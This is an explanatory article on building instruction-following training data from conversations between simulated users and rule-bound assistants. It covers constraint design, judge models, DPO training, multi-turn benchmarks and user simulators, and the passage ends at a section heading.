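# Generating instruction-following training data from conversations between simulated users and assistants

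## What the method produces and where it came from

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements people set for its replies, such as a word limit, a tone or a forbidden topic. Developers train this ability with examples. Long example conversations are expensive for people to write, but language models can write them instead. One model plays a user, another plays an assistant bound by written rules, and a model or a program then checks the assistant's replies and marks each rule as met or not met. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab.

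Each such rule is a constraint that a reply either satisfies or doesn't. The system prompt, which is the standing instructions an assistant receives before the user speaks, contains these constraints and a description of the role the assistant should play.

### One dialogue and what comes out of it

Huang and colleagues print the role description for Blame Shifter Master, a chatbot that advises office workers whose colleagues push blame onto them. Its system prompt has nine constraints. For example, a reply must use the phrase "wise decision-maker" whenever the user mentions a boss, begin with "First, stay calm" if it offers a solution, and always end with some encouragement. They also print a description of a simulated user, Marco Rossi, a 45-year-old marketing manager in San Francisco who is learning his late grandmother's Italian recipes.

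In an invented exchange between the two, Marco complains that his boss has blamed him for a late campaign. The assistant first tells him to stay calm, grants that the boss is usually a wise decision-maker, suggests writing down who approved which deadline, and closes by assuring Marco that he can handle this. Marco then asks whether he should just bring the boss a lasagne. The pipeline samples several replies to that second question (Huang and colleagues sample five). Reply A follows all three rules and recommends saving the lasagne for after the meeting. Reply B opens with a joke about pasta, recommends a quick word with the boss, leaves out the required phrase, and ends warmly.

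| Constraint | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "wise decision-maker" when the user mentions a boss | met | not met |
| Begins a solution with "First, stay calm" | met | not met |
| Ends with encouragement | met | met |

The method produces three kinds of training material: conversation histories, constraint labels and preference pairs. In this example, the history is the system prompt and everything said so far, and the labels are the six verdicts in the table. The two replies to the same prompt form a preference pair, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. Their labels differ on two constraints, so the pair has a gap of two.

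Those verdicts come from either a short program, called a checker, or a judge model, which is a language model that evaluates replies. A checker can search for "wise decision-maker" and will return the same answer every time. It is harder to write code that tells whether a closing line is encouraging, so a judge model reads the text and decides. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long conversations with several constraints, divides the checks in the same way. A program checks whether a reply contains each keyword a given number of times, and a judge model assesses most requirements like keeping the persona of a tour guide.

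The conversation histories can be used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given replies. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the teacher model to write the histories. The replies in the preference pairs came from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller model from Meta that was also the model they trained by default (the target model).

### The DPO loss

SFT only ever shows a model what to write. Preference pairs also show it what to avoid, and the usual way to train on them is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Training minimizes this loss:

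$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt. In a conversation that means the system prompt, the history and the latest user message.
- $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
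- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to reply $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training.
- $h(y)$ is the difference between the logarithms of those two probabilities. It is positive when training has made reply $y$ more likely and negative when training has made it less likely.
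- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly departures from the reference model count. Huang and colleagues use 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ that scores replies, then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the shortcut. The best possible model under that recipe has a known form:

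$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The standard model of pairwise preference, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss, and the separate reward model is gone.

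Before training, the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both replies, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of reply A by 5 and lowers that of reply B by 5, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss drops to 0.31.

The loss has no term for constraints. It only reflects that A was preferred to B, so training pushes the model toward A on every difference between the two replies, the pasta joke as well as the missing phrase. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how the pairs are constructed.

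### Two senses of self-play

"Self-play" is a slightly unfortunate name for this method because, in game-playing AI, it already meant a program improving by playing against itself. *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024) traces that earlier kind of self-play from backgammon programs of the 1990s to AlphaGo, which was trained on human experts' moves before it played itself, and then to successors that needed no human games and eventually did not need to be given the rules. Self-play works in games because the game itself determines the winner and the opponent gets stronger whenever the player does.

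Neither holds for Marco and his chatbot. Their conversation has no winner, and the two roles cooperate to produce text. Any verdict on that text has to come from outside the conversation, from a checker, a judge model or a person. Huang and colleagues' version is slightly adversarial, since they instruct the simulated user to ask questions that will trigger the assistant's constraints. But the simulated user gains nothing when the assistant breaks a rule, and doesn't learn from it. The cooperative sense matters for training data, and some researchers, including Ulmer and colleagues, avoid the confusion by using the term "self-talk".

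In *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) took the term "self-play" from the game-playing literature and applied it to two bots that talk to each other to generate a dataset.

### From rule-based bots to chat models

Shah and colleagues' framework, Machines Talking To Machines, predates chatbots that can hold a conversation unaided. A developer supplied a database connection and a list of attributes a user might care about, such as film, date, time and number of tickets for a cinema. The software then picked a user profile, such as someone who states all their wishes at once, and a goal, which was sometimes deliberately impossible. Two rule-based bots, one playing the user and the other the system, exchanged abstract moves such as "inform(date=tomorrow, time=evening)" until the user reached the goal or the turns ran out.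 Templates turned the moves into stilted sentences, and crowd workers rewrote the whole outline as natural conversation. Two more workers checked that each rewritten line kept its meaning. The process could finish in under eight hours, and the team released 3,000 dialogues about booking cinema tickets and restaurant tables.

The bots fixed the meaning of each turn before anyone wrote the words, so most of the labels needed no separate annotation. Today's pipelines keep part of this advantage, since they know the constraints before the conversation starts, but they still have to check whether each reply met them. The main objection to both approaches is that a simulated user does only what its designers built it to do, whereas people talking freely might do something nobody anticipated. Shah and colleagues conceded this but argued that a commercial chatbot needs reliable coverage of the important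 cases more than it needs surprises. Their argument is reasonable for a chatbot that books tickets but weaker for a general assistant.

Researchers then began using large language models to write the data. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a pool of 175 human-written tasks and had it produce about 52,000 new instructions, with example inputs and answers, on which they then fine-tuned GPT-3. Each instruction was a single request. In 2023, three projects generated whole conversations by having chat models play both user and assistant. CAMEL gave one model the role of a user with a task and another the role of an assistant with relevant expertise, and had them work through the task together, though the assistant sometimes started giving the instructions. Baize had ChatGPT write both sides of a conversation from a seed question taken from sites such as Quora and Stack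 Overflow. UltraChat used two separate instances of ChatGPT, one per role, and produced about 1.5 million dialogues.

None of the three was built around constraints that each reply could be judged against. Ulmer and colleagues came closer by asking which dialogues were worth training on. A 30-billion-parameter model played clients, and a 7-billion-parameter model played agents, such as a doctor or a genie, that were supposed to work through a fixed series of questions. Software measured how far through the series each conversation got. The researchers trained the agent on different selections from roughly 9,000 dialogues, then ran 100 test conversations with each trained version.

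Selecting which dialogues to train on made most of the difference. The untrained agent brought 26% of its conversations to a proper end, and training on all the dialogues raised that only to 29%. Training on the best 5%, about 450 dialogues, raised it to 36%. Stricter filters did worse. Keeping the best 1% gave 29%, and requiring at least six completed steps gave 22%, probably because so little data was left. Nine human raters broadly agreed with the automatic measure about the 5% filter, but not about a filter that kept dialogues with at least five completed steps. That filter had scored well on the automatic measure, but the raters found the resulting agent no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. These models and samples are small, but larger pipelines can also have filters that score well on their own metric without producing dialogues that people find better.

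### Why anyone wants many turns

Real conversations are abundant, but few come with a known list of constraints and a verdict on each one. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) searched a million real chats for constraints that were clear, broadly usable and not trivially easy. They kept 1,446, but still had to generate the conversations around them. Adding stock rules to existing single requests is easy, but Huang and colleagues point out that stringing such requests together rarely produces a coherent conversation.

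The other reason is that models seem to follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on multi-turn interaction, cites a 2024 benchmark called MT-Eval, on which most models did markedly worse over several turns than in one. The size of the drop depends heavily on what is counted, and the two benchmarks Huang and colleagues use to test their trained models show why.

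Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, test whether models obey system prompts. Twenty-one trained annotators selected 500 system prompts from thousands in online logs and rewrote them, with five user turns for each. Every turn has a handwritten checklist of the constraints that apply to it, 2.4 on average, and some turns ask for things the system prompt forbids. GPT-4o does the judging and agrees with human evaluators more than 94% of the time. Let $s_{ijk}$ be 1 if the reply in turn $j$ of conversation $i$ meets its $k$-th constraint and 0 if not, with $c_{ij}$ constraints in that turn, $m$ conversations and $n$ turns in each. The benchmark reports three numbers:

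$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_{ij}}\sum_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk} \qquad \text{ISR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{a}\prod_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of constraints each reply meets, averaged over all replies. The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of replies that meet all their constraints. The session stability rate (SSR) is the number of perfect replies before the first imperfect one, divided by the number of turns. Suppose a conversation has five turns, and every reply is perfect except the third, which meets one of its two constraints. The CSR is 90% and the ISR is 80%, but the SSR is 40% because only two replies come before the failure. If the failure were in turn five instead,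 the SSR would be 80%.

In the conversations whose turns build on one another, GPT-4o gave a perfect first reply 84.8% of the time and five perfect replies in a row 33.7% of the time. A run of perfect replies can only get rarer as turns are added, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o got worse during the conversation. A model with a steady 80% chance of a perfect reply in every turn would give five in a row 33% of the time.

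He, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IF*, check responses with programs instead of a judge model. They extended IFEval, a set of single requests with constraints that a program can verify, into 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, with each new turn adding an instruction. The main score averages strict and loose versions of two accuracies. One is the share of individual instructions followed, and the other is the share of conversations in which the model has followed every instruction up to the current turn. The loose version disregards things like an introductory sentence that breaks an all-capitals rule. Scores fell from the first turn to the third for all 14 models, with OpenAI's o1-preview dropping from 0.877 to 0.707.

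Here too, some of the drop comes from the test itself, because models have more instructions to follow by turn three. He and colleagues therefore also computed a forgetting ratio, the share of instructions followed in one turn that the model broke in the next. Models generally forgot more between turns one and two than between turns two and three, which does not fit a pattern of steadily worsening memory.

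SEQUOR gives the clearest evidence of real decline. Its conversations run for 50 turns, and the judge scores every reply. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns when a single constraint was stated at the start and never changed, and by 63% when constraints were added one after another, up to three. Part of this may be an artefact, because the researchers dropped the oldest turns when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, and those could include the turn that stated the constraint. But accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed test where every active constraint had appeared within the last 15 turns.

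By contrast, Xu and colleagues found no decline between four and ten turns. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as ones stated just before the final reply. They did worse when they had to meet several constraints at once. Across 14 models, the average share of tasks with every constraint met fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, while the share of individual constraints met stayed roughly flat.

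The two findings are compatible, since 50 turns is a lot more than ten. The difference in design probably matters too. In ComplexIF a strong model has already written the earlier replies, and the model under test supplies only the last one. In SEQUOR each model continues from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. Qin and colleagues saw signs that such mistakes affect later replies. When they replaced a model's past replies with correct ones, its later replies improved, mostly in conversations whose turns depended on each other.

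For generating training data, the number of constraints in force at once looks at least as important as the number of turns. Huang and colleagues stop their dialogues at five turns but ask for 6 to 12 constraints in every system prompt. This gives a model good practice at following many rules at once, but much less obviously at remembering one rule for 50 turns.

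## Writing the roles and their constraints

Before a conversation starts, each model needs a profile describing the role it will play. For the assistants, Huang and colleagues took descriptions of custom chatbots that people had built and had a language model expand each into a full system prompt with its own constraints. They call the resulting collection of 30,000 system prompts SysBank. Training uses only about 2,500 of them, along with about 2,500 user profiles.

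Starting from real chatbots makes sense because a model asked to invent thousands of assistants from scratch would probably produce fitness coaches and travel planners over and over, and would be unlikely to produce one that specializes in avoiding blame at work.

### Where the simulated users come from

The user profiles are based on Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built it for *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* by showing a language model texts from the web and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A clinical guideline on injections for children, for example, yielded the persona of a paediatric nurse. Some people, such as young children, leave little trace on the web, so they also asked the model who was close to each persona. Asking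 this about the nurse yielded a chronically ill child in the nurse's care. The researchers repeated this second step six times, then removed personas that scored above 0.9 for similarity to another, in wording or in meaning.

A threshold of 0.9 only removes near-copies, so Persona Hub describes far fewer than a billion different kinds of people. This hardly matters to a project that needs 2,500 users, because it can afford to be much pickier. Ge and colleagues themselves suggest a cut-off of 0.5 when variety counts for more than quantity. (Whether personas make the finished data measurably more varied is a separate question.)

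A sentence or two isn't much to act from, so Huang and colleagues expand each persona into a fuller profile, such as that of Marco Rossi, the marketing manager with the late Italian grandmother. This expansion can distort the people it describes. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas, starting from US census data and letting language models add more and more of the detail. The more the models wrote, the more positive the descriptions became. Words like "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was mostly missing. The personas' opinions also shifted. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the most freely written personas gave every state to the Democrats.

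Marco fits this pattern closely. Although training data for instruction following doesn't have to predict elections, it does need some impatient, confused or rude users, because real assistants have rules for dealing with them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* contains six million synthetic Americans whose demographics and occupations follow official statistics. Using it would give a more accurate mix of jobs and places, but models still write the personas, so the cheerfulness may well remain. Asking for some bad-tempered users when expanding the profiles might help more.

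### What goes into a system prompt

Huang and colleagues draw the 6 to 12 constraints in each system prompt from six types: content, format, style, role, logic and behaviour. SysBench uses a similar list, which Qin and colleagues drew up partly by clustering real system prompts. It has action and background instead of behaviour and logic.

Huang and colleagues also cap the number of constraints from the rarer types. Qin and colleagues report a similar imbalance in real system prompts, which usually contain no more than one role or background constraint but can contain several constraints of the other types. A cap is especially useful for roles, since an assistant told to be both a pirate and a butler has conflicting instructions.

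Even the minimum of six constraints is high compared with similar work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, also has a teacher model play the user, but its 13,000 conversations average only 2.7 rubrics (written criteria for judging the reply) each. The comparison is a little unfair because many of Huang and colleagues' constraints apply only when a condition, called a trigger, is met. For example, Blame Shifter Master has to say "wise decision-maker" only when the user mentions a boss.

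The instructions for writing profiles also require that the constraints not conflict with one another and that a single round of conversation be enough to judge each one. A rule like "never repeat a joke" would fail the second requirement, because a judge would have to read the whole conversation to apply it.

### A cooking assistant with six constraints

A hypothetical assistant helps people cook dinner at home. Its profile describes a friendly, practical kitchen adviser, and its system prompt contains the fewest constraints that Huang and colleagues allow.

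| | Constraint | Type | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Use at most 120 words | format | always |
| B | Give quantities in metric units | content | when the reply gives a quantity |
| C | Address the user as "chef" | style | always |
| D | Offer a substitute when the user mentions an allergy | behaviour | when the user mentions an allergy |
| E | Do not use a bulleted list | format | always |
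| F | End with a question | behaviour | always |

The types are partly a matter of taste. D could just as well count as logic, since it has an "if" in it.

Now suppose Marco wants to make pesto for a niece who is allergic to nuts. The following reply meets all six constraints:

> Use toasted sunflower seeds instead of pine nuts, chef. Blend 30 grams of them with 50 grams of basil, a clove of garlic, 40 grams of Parmesan and 100 millilitres of olive oil, and check the seed packet for a nut warning. How many people are you feeding?

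Some of these constraints are much easier to check than others. A short program can count the words, find "chef", look for bullet points and check whether the last character is a question mark. It can also catch most breaches of B by searching for the words "cups" and "ounces". Deciding whether sunflower seeds are a sensible substitute requires a judge model or a person.

### Three sources of constraints

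Developers can write constraints for a particular role, attach constraints from a fixed pool to any request, or extract them from real conversations. Xu and colleagues use a fixed pool in one half of ComplexIF, with 54 constraints from an earlier benchmark called IFBench. For SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues used a model to extract from real conversations every rule that users had set for the form, style or structure of a reply.

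A fixed pool is the least realistic of the three. Xu and colleagues take existing requests, remove their existing constraints on the output, draw new constraints from the pool, and have a model rewrite each new constraint to sound natural in the user's message. But nobody had a reason to want that constraint with that request. A pool could supply the cooking assistant's word limit and ban on bullet points, but probably not its allergy rule, which only makes sense for an assistant that deals with food.

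Extracted constraints should be the most realistic, since real people typed them. Some are ordinary, such as "Present facts in bullet point form". Others are instructions to replace every "c" with a "b", or to put an asterisk or a tilde at the end of verbs. The chats date from 2023 and come from two public sites for trying out chatbots, where many visitors were presumably playing with the models rather than working. Canaverde and colleagues excluded content constraints, which are hard to extract and rarely carry over from one subject to another. They then assigned the remaining constraints at random to conversations with users from Persona Hub, so some pairings are probably unrealistic, such as a gardener who wants every answer in the style of a rap battle.

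Constraints written for a role suit the assistant and one another, although no user ever asked for them. This kind of realism seems more useful for teaching a model to obey system prompts, because a company that sets up a chatbot also chooses its rules to suit a purpose.

Constraints written to fit particular tasks are harder to check with programs. Half of Xu and colleagues' benchmark uses a pool of constraints that each come with a program to check them. For the other half, a model wrote about 10,000 criteria to fit particular tasks, based on lists that people had written. Programs could check only a fifth of these criteria, and the rest needed a judge model. SEQUOR uses a judge model for all its checks.

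*Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a way to combine the approaches, in which a model adds one to five constraints to a request by choosing from a prepared list or proposing its own. A role-based pipeline could do the same, and could also require every system prompt to include a few constraints that a program can check.

### Constraints that contradict each other

Each new constraint can clash with any constraint already in the system prompt. Six constraints make 15 pairs, and twelve make 66. If, for illustration, each pair had an independent 1% chance of clashing, about 14% of system prompts with six constraints would contain a contradiction, and about 48% of those with twelve. Longer lists of constraints therefore need more screening.

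Two constraints that contradict each other spoil the labels. Every reply fails at least one of them, so the labels only record which one the model happened to drop.

A seventh constraint telling the cooking assistant to write at least 200 words would plainly clash with the 120-word limit. A rule to finish every reply with "Buon appetito!" is easier to miss as a contradiction, but it would prevent the assistant from ending with a question. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well models notice contradictions. They wrote 100 requests with several constraints each, added contradictory constraints to copies of them, and asked models whether each version contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model reported. GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote Huang and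 colleagues' dialogues, scored 85.9% when the clashing constraints were of the same type and 78.9% when they were of different types. Random guessing would score about 50%.

Those conflicts were also unusually clear, because human annotators had revised the ambiguous ones, such as a request for a "brief" email that also had to contain 150 to 200 words. Contradictions in ordinary system prompts are probably harder to spot. A model that overlooks some contradictions when asked to find them will presumably also write some, so Huang and colleagues' instruction to avoid conflicts is a weak safeguard on its own.

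People can screen a small pool of constraints partly by hand. Xu and colleagues marked six constraints that cannot be combined with any other, such as one that requires the response to be only a choice from a list of options, which rules out a minimum length. They also had the simulated user ask only for content, never for a format, so that the user's messages couldn't contradict a constraint. SysBank is too large to screen by hand, because its 30,000 system prompts have at least six constraints each, or at least 180,000 in total.

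The alternative is to generate replies and check whether any meets every constraint. Xu and colleagues sampled up to eight replies from a strong model and discarded the task if every reply failed. Canaverde and colleagues tested constraints in groups of three, each paired with 100 tasks. Three judge models first had to agree that the constraints were compatible in at least 70% of the tasks. Other models then wrote replies, and for at least 70% of the tasks, the judges had to agree that some reply met all three constraints. This left 948 usable groups.

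Sampling catches contradictions that a model would miss by just reading the rules, but it also discards system prompts that are merely difficult. If a model has a 5% chance of meeting every constraint in a single reply, it has only a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The filter would therefore discard about two thirds of such prompts even though nothing is wrong with them. Something like this seems to have happened to Xu and colleagues, who had to rebalance their set because most of the tasks left after filtering had a single constraint and a few types dominated. A pipeline for training data would do better to look more closely at a prompt after eight failures than to discard it, since a model most needs practice on hard prompts.

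Some contradictions appear only when a particular message triggers them. "Never change a traditional recipe" conflicts with the cooking assistant's system prompt only when somebody mentions an allergy, so the test has to include a message about one. A 70% threshold could also let the contradiction through, because most questions about dinner wouldn't bring the two rules into conflict.

### Constraints that no reply can be judged on

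Suppose the cooking assistant's system prompt also said "be inspiring" and "make the recipes gradually harder". Two careful readers could disagree about whether a pesto recipe is inspiring. Nobody can tell from one reply whether the recipes are getting harder, so the second rule also breaks the requirement that a single round be enough to judge a constraint. Huang and colleagues list examples of constraints that proved hard to judge or to reverse. One of these constraints breaks a rule in their own instructions for writing profiles, so asking a model for checkable constraints evidently doesn't guarantee getting them.

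Canaverde and colleagues tried to screen out subjective constraints, such as "Write a creative response", by measuring agreement between judge models. They had models write replies that tried to follow each constraint on 100 tasks, and kept the constraint only if three judges gave the same verdict in at least 70% of cases. A separate filter removed constraints that models tend to meet without being asked, such as "Answer in proper English". Yet one of their published groups of three constraints contains "Write in a creative and new way". Three language models can evidently agree on what counts as creative, but a human reader might not agree with them. Comparing a sample of the models' verdicts with human ones would be a stricter test.

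Another approach is to ask whether a constraint has a clear opposite. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) needed pairs of conflicting instructions, so it used a model to decide whether each constraint had a meaningful opposite. "Include at least 3 examples" passes because "Do not include any examples" contradicts it. The model had to reject constraints that were too vague or merely described the task. This also tests quite well whether a constraint can be judged, because a judge who cannot say what breaking a rule would look like cannot reliably spot a breach. The test particularly suits Huang and colleagues' method, which later rewrites some unmet constraints as their opposites. "Use at most 120 words" becomes "use more than 120 words", but it is hard to write a clear opposite for "be inspiring".

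### Triggers that never fire

Even a clear constraint that is compatible with all the others is useless if it never applies. If no user ever mentions an allergy, the cooking assistant never has to offer a substitute. Huang and colleagues count a constraint that doesn't apply as met, so every reply would pass the allergy rule. Two replies would never differ on it, and training on them would teach the model nothing about allergies. The automatic passes also inflate the model's score. If the user mentions an allergy in one turn out of five and the assistant ignores it, the assistant still scores 80% on the allergy rule.

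Canaverde and colleagues' filters would probably remove the allergy rule. They keep only constraints that make sense for at least 70% of tasks, and few everyday questions involve an allergy. This avoids silent triggers, but it also removes nearly all conditional rules, which a cooking assistant or a customer service bot needs.

Huang and colleagues keep the conditional rules and rely on the simulated user to meet their conditions. How well this works depends partly on who the user is. Marco can easily have a niece with a nut allergy, but he is unlikely to meet the condition of a rule about what to do when the user is twelve years old. A developer can count how often each rule's condition is met across the finished dialogues. If a condition is never met, the developer can pair the assistant with a more suitable user or drop the rule.

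## Choosing the model that plays the user

A language model writes Marco's messages based on his profile. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write both his messages and the assistant's. Other researchers also usually take a model built to be a helpful assistant and tell it to act as a user.

Playing the user calls for different habits from playing the assistant. A good assistant writes complete, polite, orderly messages, but people asking for help often don't. A real user might type "pesto but no nuts" and get annoyed by a page-long reply.

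The cheapest way to simulate a user is to tell a model what the user wants and ask it to keep the user's messages short and a bit vague. A developer can improve on this by copying the opening message from a real conversation, so that the model writes only the later user messages. The prompt can also include a persona, which may be a biography or a description of the user's manner, such as impatience or careless typing. The most expensive option is to fine-tune a model on messages that real users wrote.

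### Training a model on the user's side

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserLM, a model fine-tuned to play the user. Its training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. UserLM learned to predict the user's messages, rather than the assistant's replies as in ordinary assistant training.

Suppose a real user typed "how do i make pesto", read the reply, typed "no pine nuts, niece is allergic", read the next reply and left. This conversation becomes three training examples. At the start, the model sees only a one-line summary of what the user wanted, and has to predict the opening message. Next it also sees that message and the first reply, and has to predict the remark about the niece. Finally it sees the whole conversation and has to predict a special marker that means the user has gone. Training minimizes

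$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log P_\theta(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $z$ is the summary, $u_t$ is the user's message number $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply to it, $K$ is the number of messages the user wrote, and $u_{K+1}$ is the end marker. The assistant's replies appear only as context, so the model never practises writing them.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the summaries and deliberately kept them vague. The summaries were needed to steer the simulated user towards a task, but the model would just repeat a fully detailed one. They trained on about 344,000 English conversations. They found that starting from a base language model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant, presumably because assistant training is hard to undo.

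The habits show when an assistant plays a user. An AI-text detector rated real users' opening messages 90% likely to be human on average, compared with 80% for messages from UserLM-8B, the larger version of UserLM, and less than 1% for those from GPT-4o-mini. In another test, the simulated user had asked a quiz question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and would like to hear the answer. The simulated user was supposed to stay in its role instead of answering. UserLM-8B did so 94% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80%, but GPT-4o answered the question more than half the time. Prompted models also hardly ever ended a conversation when a real user would have, though this matters little to Huang and colleagues, who stop after five turns anyway.

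Assistants also perform worse when UserLM plays the user. On coding and maths problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to realism, but some of it probably occurred because the assistant received less of the information it needed. UserLM-8B revealed only about three quarters of the information in the task, roughly ten percentage points less than the prompted models.

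UserLM-8B also added demands that were not in the task, at a rate of 44% compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Some were ordinary constraints that real users often add, such as a required function name or a ban on a built-in function. But in a pipeline that labels replies against a fixed list of constraints, an added demand might contradict the system prompt, and no label would record whether the assistant met it.

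### Does a more realistic user produce a better assistant?

A simulated user's resemblance to people matters only if it helps train better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on assistants directly by training them with different simulated users and then having people compare them.

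The assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning. In each conversation, a simulated user sent it up to five messages. Two judge models then read the whole conversation, along with a summary of the user's goal that the assistant never saw, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Training made higher-scoring conversations more likely. One run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The runs used the same starting assistant, judges, scoring instructions and training method, and differed only in the simulated user. Every simulated user came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, either prompted or fine-tuned on WildChat much as UserLM was.

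For the human test, 283 people picked a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. Each wrote at least five messages and, after each message, chose the better of two replies shown side by side from anonymous assistants. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. With ties counted as half a win, the assistant trained with the prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted user.

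An entire training run with a prompted user produced no change that people could notice. However, the comparison is slightly unfair because the prompted user in this test wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned one started from real ones. Some of the difference may come from the openings alone.

A second test, WildBench, distinguishes between the two. It consists of 1,024 real conversations, kept out of the training data, in which the assistant writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own checklist of about 11 items, and here three judge models voted on whether the reply met each item.

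| Training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| With a prompted user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Prompted user, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompted user, real opening, varied manner | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned user, real opening | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| No simulated user, single replies in real conversations | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The fine-tuned user beats the plain prompted one by 7.9 percentage points on the checklists. Starting with a real opening message accounts for 3.0 of those points, and copying one takes almost no effort. Varying the user's manner (impatient, fond of tangents, full of typos) adds 1.1, which is within the margin of error. The remaining 3.8 points, about half of the advantage, come from more realistic messages later in the conversation.

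The last row of the table slightly weakens the case for simulated users in general. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without one, by having it write single replies in the middle of real conversations, and it tied with the best simulator-trained assistant on WildBench. That test suits this method because it has the same form as the training. In simulated conversations of several turns, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher, but only by one or two points out of 100. A developer who has plenty of real conversations and just wants a generally helpful assistant might reasonably skip the simulation. Skipping it is harder for someone teaching a model to obey system prompts, because suitable real conversations are scarce.

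Prompting a newer or larger model to play the user did not clearly improve the trained assistant. The assistant's win rate over its untrained version was 61.3% with the original 14-billion-parameter user, and 60.0% and 63.3% with newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger fine-tuned users did produce better assistants, though nearly all of the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The win rate was 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. Even the smallest fine-tuned user produced a better assistant than the largest prompted one.

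The researchers then paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. The assistant trained with the plain prompted user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the prompted user and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. It also scored 82.8 with another fine-tuned user, built from later conversations that were mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT. An assistant trained with a prompted user evidently learns partly how to please that particular user. Testing an assistant only with the simulator it trained with would not reveal this.

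### Length and format did not improve

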